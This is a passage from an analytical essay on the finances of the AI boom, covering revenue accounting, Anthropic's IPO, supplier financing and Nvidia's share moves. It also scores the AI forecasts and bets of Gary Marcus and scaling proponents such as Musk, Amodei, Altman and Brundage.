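These marketplaces make the two companies' revenues hard to compare. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the AI company can report either $100 or $80 in revenue. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts such sales in full and OpenAI doesn't. It also reported that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had been raised to match Anthropic's method. Part of Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI comes from this difference in accounting.

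Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, above its proposed range. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it was the largest IPO ever. The price rose 17% on the first day, while US share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Marcus (2026) had written three days earlier, in *Game over, man?*, that the fundamentals didn't justify the valuation and that selling the shares in a falling market wouldn't be easy.

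Whether the buyers in the sale paid too much depends on Anthropic's profits years from now. Earlier in 2026 the data company PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. Raising the revenue in proportion to the new valuation gives about $540 billion to $700 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $67 billion a year, so it would have to grow eight- to tenfold by 2030. It grew faster than that in the past year alone, but from a much smaller base. It has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, which will be hard to pay for if growth slows, even though it had $131 billion in hand before the sale.

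### Borrowing and supplier financing

JP Morgan expected the hyperscalers' own cash and the market for highly rated bonds to cover almost all data centre costs in 2026. It expected data centres to need more than $1.4 trillion in 2030, which those sources cannot supply, according to INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*.

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", conditions that could make trouble in one company spread more easily to others. It also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. The Bank was describing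 what would happen without those profits, and didn't predict that they would fail to arrive.

Debt matters because it has to be repaid by a fixed date. A hyperscaler that pays for a data centre out of its own profits can wait several years for customers, and if they never come, its shareholders bear the loss. A smaller company that borrowed the money may go bankrupt after one bad year, even if demand would have recovered in the next. Its lenders then lose money too and may stop lending to healthier companies.

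"Circular" refers to deals in which a supplier funds its customer's purchases. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a company that rents out computing, and the company uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $10 billion in sales. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, Nvidia has in effect spent $3 billion on a stake in its customer. If the customer finds people to rent the chips, the deal works out well for both companies. If it doesn't, the stake may be worthless, and Nvidia's past sales will have overstated demand.

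Supplier finance is common. Car makers, for example, have long lent money to their customers. It is riskier when the borrowers all depend on the same boom. Marcus cited Nscale, a young cloud company that had reportedly taken on more commitments than it could meet. OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion in late 2026, even after lowering its target, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites. Both cases suggest that money was becoming harder to get. They don't show how much demand for chips would disappear without supplier finance, and nobody outside the companies seems to have a good estimate.

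### Nvidia's shares in November

Tangermann's *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company on November 12, 2026, after revelations about relationships with employees and with a suspected Chinese spy. The shares had already been slipping before he left. By November 20 they were down more than 29% since the end of October, although Nvidia had just reported strong quarterly results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026).

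Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23 after the US government intervened, while an independent investigation continued (Betz, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO effective immediately following US government input*, 2026). Nvidia closed 31% higher that day, at $164.50, and the cloud company CoreWeave rose 22% (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23*, 2026). Nvidia fell again the next day as investors turned back to the political and governance risks (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia slips as investors assess risks surrounding Huang’s return as CEO*, 2026). Tangermann reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was also looking into Nvidia's accounting. By November 25 the share price was about $142, below its level when Huang left but about 13% above its level just before he returned.

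On November 13 Marcus listed the losses of Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave and wrote that they looked like a bubble popping. By November 16 he thought it was "game over" for the current AI bubble. These share prices are poor evidence for his argument about returns, though he may turn out to be right. Nvidia's market value rose by almost $1 trillion on November 23 without a matching increase in the value customers got from AI. The price rose because investors changed their minds about the company's management, legal position and dealings with the government.

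Share prices can also fall sharply and recover. In April 2025, Marcus (2025) noted in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that Nvidia had lost a third of its value since January, and suggested that the bubble might be deflating. By that October, Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, more than any company before it.

After Huang left, the Wall Street Journal reported that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, would probably cut back Nvidia's investments in its customers. If investors sold shares in CoreWeave and similar companies for that reason, and bought them back when Huang returned, they believed, as Marcus does, that these companies depended on Nvidia's money. But the whole market rose on November 23, so it is hard to tell how much of the movement in these shares came from this belief.

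The fall in Alphabet's share price in October is also weak evidence about AI's profitability. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost $500 billion in market value in one day after reporting that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Investors were worried about its spending, but also about slower growth in search advertising. AI may be causing that slowdown, and it could seriously damage Google's main business precisely because people find AI useful.

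### What customers have gained

If customers gain nothing from AI, they will eventually stop paying for it, however good the suppliers' accounts look today. Marcus says that many studies show a lack of return. The best known is "The GenAI Divide", which MIT's NANDA project published in the summer of 2025. Press coverage typically highlighted its finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed to pay off, as Lichtenberg (2025) did in *‘It’s almost tragic’*.

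The evidence behind the number was thin. NANDA's researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior managers. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked at an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into full use with a measurable effect. Critics pointed out that the 5% is a share of all the organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded. By comparison, about 40% of organisations had put general chatbots into use.

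The report's test was also demanding, since it required a measurable effect on profit soon after the pilot. A tool that saves every lawyer in a firm two hours a week may fail that test if the firm never measures the saving. The researchers found employees using personal chatbot accounts at work in most companies, which suggests that people were getting benefits that the projects did not capture. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it had some interest in concluding that existing tools were inadequate.

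Later surveys used better samples and found milder but still disappointing results. For "Firm Data on AI", published in February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives at firms chosen to represent the economies of the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives that the accounting firm PwC published in January 2026, 56% said AI had brought neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and 12% said it had brought both.

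These surveys are good evidence that by early 2026 most firms had not noticed large gains. But they rely on the impressions of executives, who may not notice that one department has become 10% faster. They also average firms that use AI heavily with firms that use it only to tidy up emails. AI companies need enough customers for whom the product is worth far more than it costs, even if most firms don't benefit, and Anthropic's sales suggest that companies that employ programmers are among those customers.

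Experiments can measure AI's effect on a particular job more directly. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. It thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The tools of late 2026 are much stronger, so both the surveys and the trials probably understate what customers can gain now.

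The programmers' mistaken belief in the first trial also weakens a common argument for the spending, that companies wouldn't buy AI unless it paid. They may buy it because their employees feel faster or their competitors are buying it. A company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month was probably not measuring the return on each request. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many customers have since set tighter spending limits or moved some work to cheaper Chinese models. If they are dropping only the uses that don't pay, the remaining revenue will be smaller but more dependable.

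### What a crash or a boom would show about scaling

Share prices and profits will probably show whether the investment can be repaid before anyone settles whether scaling can produce AGI. People on both sides will be tempted to treat the financial result as an answer to the question about AGI.

A crash would show that investors had expected too much money, or expected it too soon. That can happen while a technology is succeeding. Internet use kept growing between 2000 and 2002, while the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value. If chips last three years instead of six, or if interest rates rise, data centres could lose money without any change in what the models can do. A crash caused by a scandal at Nvidia would be even weaker evidence about the technology.

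A crash could also delay the test of the scaling thesis. If developers could no longer raise money for more compute, progress might slow even if scaling still worked. Anyone citing that slowdown as evidence for Marcus would have to check whether models were improving less for the same increase in compute.

Large profits would be equally weak evidence that scaling leads to AGI, because a company could earn them with a model that excels at only a few kinds of work. Altman's claim that the value of intelligence grows faster than its cost could also be true for a while, then stop being true well before models reach AGI.

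Marcus has written that AI could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market, but only if a different and more reliable kind is developed. In the June article he called it premature to bet so much on the present kind, though he allowed that a better one might well be worth what companies are spending on data centres. If a hybrid system of the sort he favours arrived in 2029, it could run in the buildings that the hyperscalers are putting up now, and those companies might then recover their money even though Marcus had been right about scaling.

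## How the forecasts and bets of both sides have turned out

Marcus has often predicted flaws in upcoming models and the end of the AI boom, and several supporters of scaling have named the year when AI would overtake people. Many of those dates have passed. The fairest way to score a forecast is by its original wording and deadline, whatever its author later said it meant. Some famous forecasts can't be scored this way because they contain words like "unreliable" and "AGI" with no test for whether those words apply.

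### Marcus on GPT-4 and on 2025

On Christmas Day 2022, eleven weeks before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published seven predictions about it. He expected it to make foolish errors, reason unreliably, state falsehoods fluently and produce output that programmers couldn't easily connect to other software. He also wrote that it would not be AGI, that developers would still be unable to align it with human values, and that scaling would be only part of the route to AGI.

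Marcus was broadly right about GPT-4, though he gave no error rates. His prediction about connecting it to other software is the easiest to check. In a test OpenAI published in August 2024, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed complicated formatting rules less than 40% of the time. A new version of GPT-4o scored 100%, with the help of a conventional program that blocked badly formed output. A few months later, Marcus claimed in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that his predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024. The prediction about connecting to other software had already failed on formatting, although a well-formed answer can still be false.

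In December 2022, Marcus also made a bolder forecast, predicting the first deaths associated with chatbots. In 2023, newspapers linked a Belgian man's suicide to his conversations with a chatbot.

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Several clearly were, as AGI did not arrive, the leading developers lost money, and AI did not replace a tenth of the workforce. He also expected few if any radiologists to lose their jobs to AI. An August 2026 article listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed radiologists' work but not replaced them.

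Other predictions in the group were almost certain to come true. Nine of the 17 said that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, reasoning errors or copyright lawsuits. Marcus also wrote that agents would be far from reliable "except possibly in very narrow use cases", without saying whether programming, where agents sold best, counted as one. Anyone who makes 17 predictions that are each 95% likely will get about 16 right, so a careful person of any opinion might have matched his score.

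His other eight predictions were riskier. He thought 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they rose steeply. He also thought there might be no "GPT-5 level" model, which he defined as one the community saw as a huge leap. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August, but many people found it incremental, so he was right by his own definition.

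Marcus also thought there might well be a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, so it is debatable whether the attack was large-scale. If this counts as a correct forecast, it is awkward for Marcus, because the hackers needed an agent that worked.

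### His predictions for 2026

Marcus's first prediction for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia also said that month that AGI had arrived.

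*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. If AGI means being able to do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, Marcus's prediction still holds. Two months after Brockman's remark, the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on every task in its trial.

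Most of the remaining predictions are too vague to score. Marcus predicted that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would "escalate", and that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", but he gave no numbers. His last prediction, that his predictions would be less accurate than the year before, comes true if the others fail.

### The timing of a crash

| Date | What Marcus wrote | What followed |
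|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The bubble "may burst quickly" once everyone realizes that profits will be elusive | Investment kept growing |
| New Year 2025 | Valuations could start to fall in 2025 | Nvidia was worth $5 trillion by October |
| April 2025 | The bubble "might possibly finally be deflating" | Nvidia's share price more than doubled in six months |
| December 2025 | People will remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble" | Anthropic's value rose from about $350 billion to about $1.5 trillion in a year |
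| November 2026 | "Game over" for the current bubble | Too early to score |

Most of these statements are hedged with words such as "may" and "could", so they are not strictly false, but they were poor guides to timing. Someone who sold Nvidia shares when Marcus wrote his April 2025 post would have got about $94 each, and the shares still traded at about $142 after the market fell in November 2026. Anyone who warns of a crash every year will eventually see one, so a fall in 2027 would not make the earlier calls correct.

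At the end of 2024, Marcus admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had not been sure that OpenAI could raise another large sum, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion.

### The supporters' dates

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020: AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person, "probably" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
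| Amodei, August 2023: a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Right, at least in text |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for code in general |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Not yet met |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | No good evidence that they did |
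| Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out new insights, "likely" | End of 2026 | Right |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: AI that can do an AI researcher's job, "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk has the worst record in the table. In January 2026, just after his second deadline had passed, he said that AI might be smarter than any person by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest.

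Amodei's forecast about code went wrong partly because he didn't specify whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Those companies were unusually keen users of AI, and most readers would have taken the forecast to cover programmers in general. He had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, which hadn't happened by March 2026 either.

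Altman's correct forecast was the more impressive because it named a new ability. In 2026 AI systems settled several well-known open problems in mathematics, some without human guidance. His statements about AGI are harder to score. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, a claim nobody outside the company could check. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he was calling AGI "an irrelevant marketing term", days before OpenAI's president announced that it had arrived. When GPT-5 was released, he compared it to an expert with a PhD in any subject but didn't say how to test that. Early users soon found it making mistakes that no such expert would make.

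Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made unusually detailed forecasts in his essay "Situational Awareness" (2024). He extrapolated growth in compute and improvements in method to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible, a claim that could still be defended if AGI doesn't arrive by then. His numbers are easier to check. He was nearly right about spending. He expected total AI investment to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, and four hyperscalers alone may spend that much. He probably overestimated the size of a single training run. He expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to equal a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run. If each newer chip does the work of two or three H100s, the run was perhaps a quarter of the size he expected.

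By mid-August, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts and counted one as correct: that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site selects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about supporters of scaling in general. More cautious people have also been wrong, by expecting progress too late. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

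### The offer to Musk

In May 2022 Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. The entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa matched the offer, and within hours other people had raised the pool to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, recount. To win, Musk would have needed AI to do at least three of these five things by 2029:

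- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

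Musk never accepted the bet, and Marcus wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that Musk "didn't have the guts". In 2024, Musk forecast that AI would surpass any one person by the end of 2025, and Marcus challenged him again. The investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, according to *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk would have lost that second bet.

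He might well have won the first. In early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030, the same threshold as in the offer. Models can now very probably do the novel and the proofs, so they would need to manage one of the other three tasks in the three years left.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage is a policy researcher who spent six years at OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, he and Marcus bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

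At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not any doubt on Marcus's part. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000.

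A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks for each task. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but they can't enter ten separate systems. A task can count even if no company has attempted it.

| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Uncertain, because models are weaker with images than with text |
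| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible |
| Write biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Uncertain, because models still invent facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Feasible for simple games, unproven for fast or complex ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible if a program looks up every citation |
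| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length is no longer an obstacle, but "bug-free" is |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | No good evidence |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | No good evidence |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Depends on whether the judges count mathematics |
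| Turn arbitrary proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably feasible |

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote in early September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be true of formal tests, but it understates what the judges are likely to find feasible. Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem the month before. For the proofs task, Marcus and Brundage later specified that a system must convert all 20 of 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics, using proofs that rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. The change came out of a discussion between Ernest Davis, who had devised the task, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it.

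The video game task is also closer to being achieved than Marcus's remark suggests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The bet allows some tailoring, so the higher score seems the relevant one. But "almost any new video game" covers much more than the small puzzles in ARC-AGI-3.

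Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win the bet. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he has to win everything else, including the bug-free code. Good human programmers usually leave some bugs in 10,000 lines, so a strict reading of that task could decide the bet. Marcus remains the favourite, though he would be a stronger one if the list had left out literary prizes.

Litt made a similar bet in 2025 that AI would not be able to write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal by 2030, and he had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

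### Ridicule and vindication

Supporters of deep learning mocked Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Without naming Marcus, Altman alluded to the essay's images in a joke about the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus recalls that Brockman mocked the title, that Yann LeCun wrote that deep learning was not hitting a wall, and that Musk was still making fun of the essay two years later.

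In June 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said on a podcast that critics should list what deep learning couldn't do, and that in five years deep learning would have done it, according to Techlife's *Gary Marcus Publicly Yells That Hinton And Musk*. Marcus had published his five tasks for Musk the day before. Hinton's deadline is June 2027, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen looks like the hardest task to finish in time. In 2016, Hinton wrongly predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said that hospitals should stop training them.

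Marcus has been quick to say that events have proved him right. He headed a November 2024 post "CONFIRMED", and in his 2025 New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.* he wrote "It now seems I was right". In April 2025, he reported that all 25 of his predictions for the year still seemed to be on track.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

Scott Alexander's *My Bet* (2022) described a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI and someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds harder ones. Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five complicated scenes right, with ten attempts at each. One scene showed a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

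Alexander declared victory after three months, based on generous readings of some of the pictures, but withdrew the claim when readers objected. He won in 2025, when a new image generator from OpenAI drew the scenes correctly. The result is good evidence that particular failures tend not to last, but it doesn't show that size alone fixed them, since the newer systems also had different designs.

Marcus made his tests harder between 2022 and 2024. Musk needed three tasks out of five, whereas Brundage needs eight out of ten, and the new list includes Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries, which almost no one could produce. But Musk's claims had also grown, from AGI by 2029 to an AI smarter than any one person by 2025, and it was reasonable to test the newer claim against the best people. Marcus and Brundage also dropped the cooking task, which made the list easier in one respect.

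Marcus's reaction to GPT-6 Astra is a better example of a shift. ARC Prize found that the model had turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions, with rules in a shorthand it had invented. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had long argued for symbolic world models. The finding supports his view that such descriptions are useful. But he had also argued that networks don't reliably acquire them through training, and there is no sign that OpenAI wrote these rules into the model by hand. He fairly noted that OpenAI hadn't explained how the system works and that nobody knew how robust the ability was. Until that is known, the result counts at least as much against his account of networks as for it.

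Some supporters, by contrast, have loosened the definition of AGI, which makes it easier to reach. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the claims about GPT-6 Astra had serious flaws when judged by the company's own definitions. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, writes that the term's meaning "has slipped" since its days in technical papers. One of Marcus's better forecasts, made at the start of 2025, was that people would keep weakening the definition.

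### What a forecasting record says about an argument

Musk's missed dates show that he is bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. They are weak evidence about whether scaling will produce it, because the scaling thesis doesn't include a date. Marcus's correct prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 is likewise weak support for his theory, since Amodei and Aschenbrenner also expected it later.

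A forecast is better evidence for an argument when it follows from that argument and would have surprised the other side. Marcus's 2024 prediction about verification and mathematics comes close to that standard, and so does Branwen's 2020 description of a coding agent built around a much larger network. Each deserves more credit for that than for many predictions that a trend would continue.

Even the Brundage bet tests only part of what Marcus believes, because its terms cover what AI systems can do but not how they must work. If a language model with a proof checker, a citation database and a compiler completes eight of the tasks, Marcus will owe $2,000 but can still say that a hybrid system won the bet.
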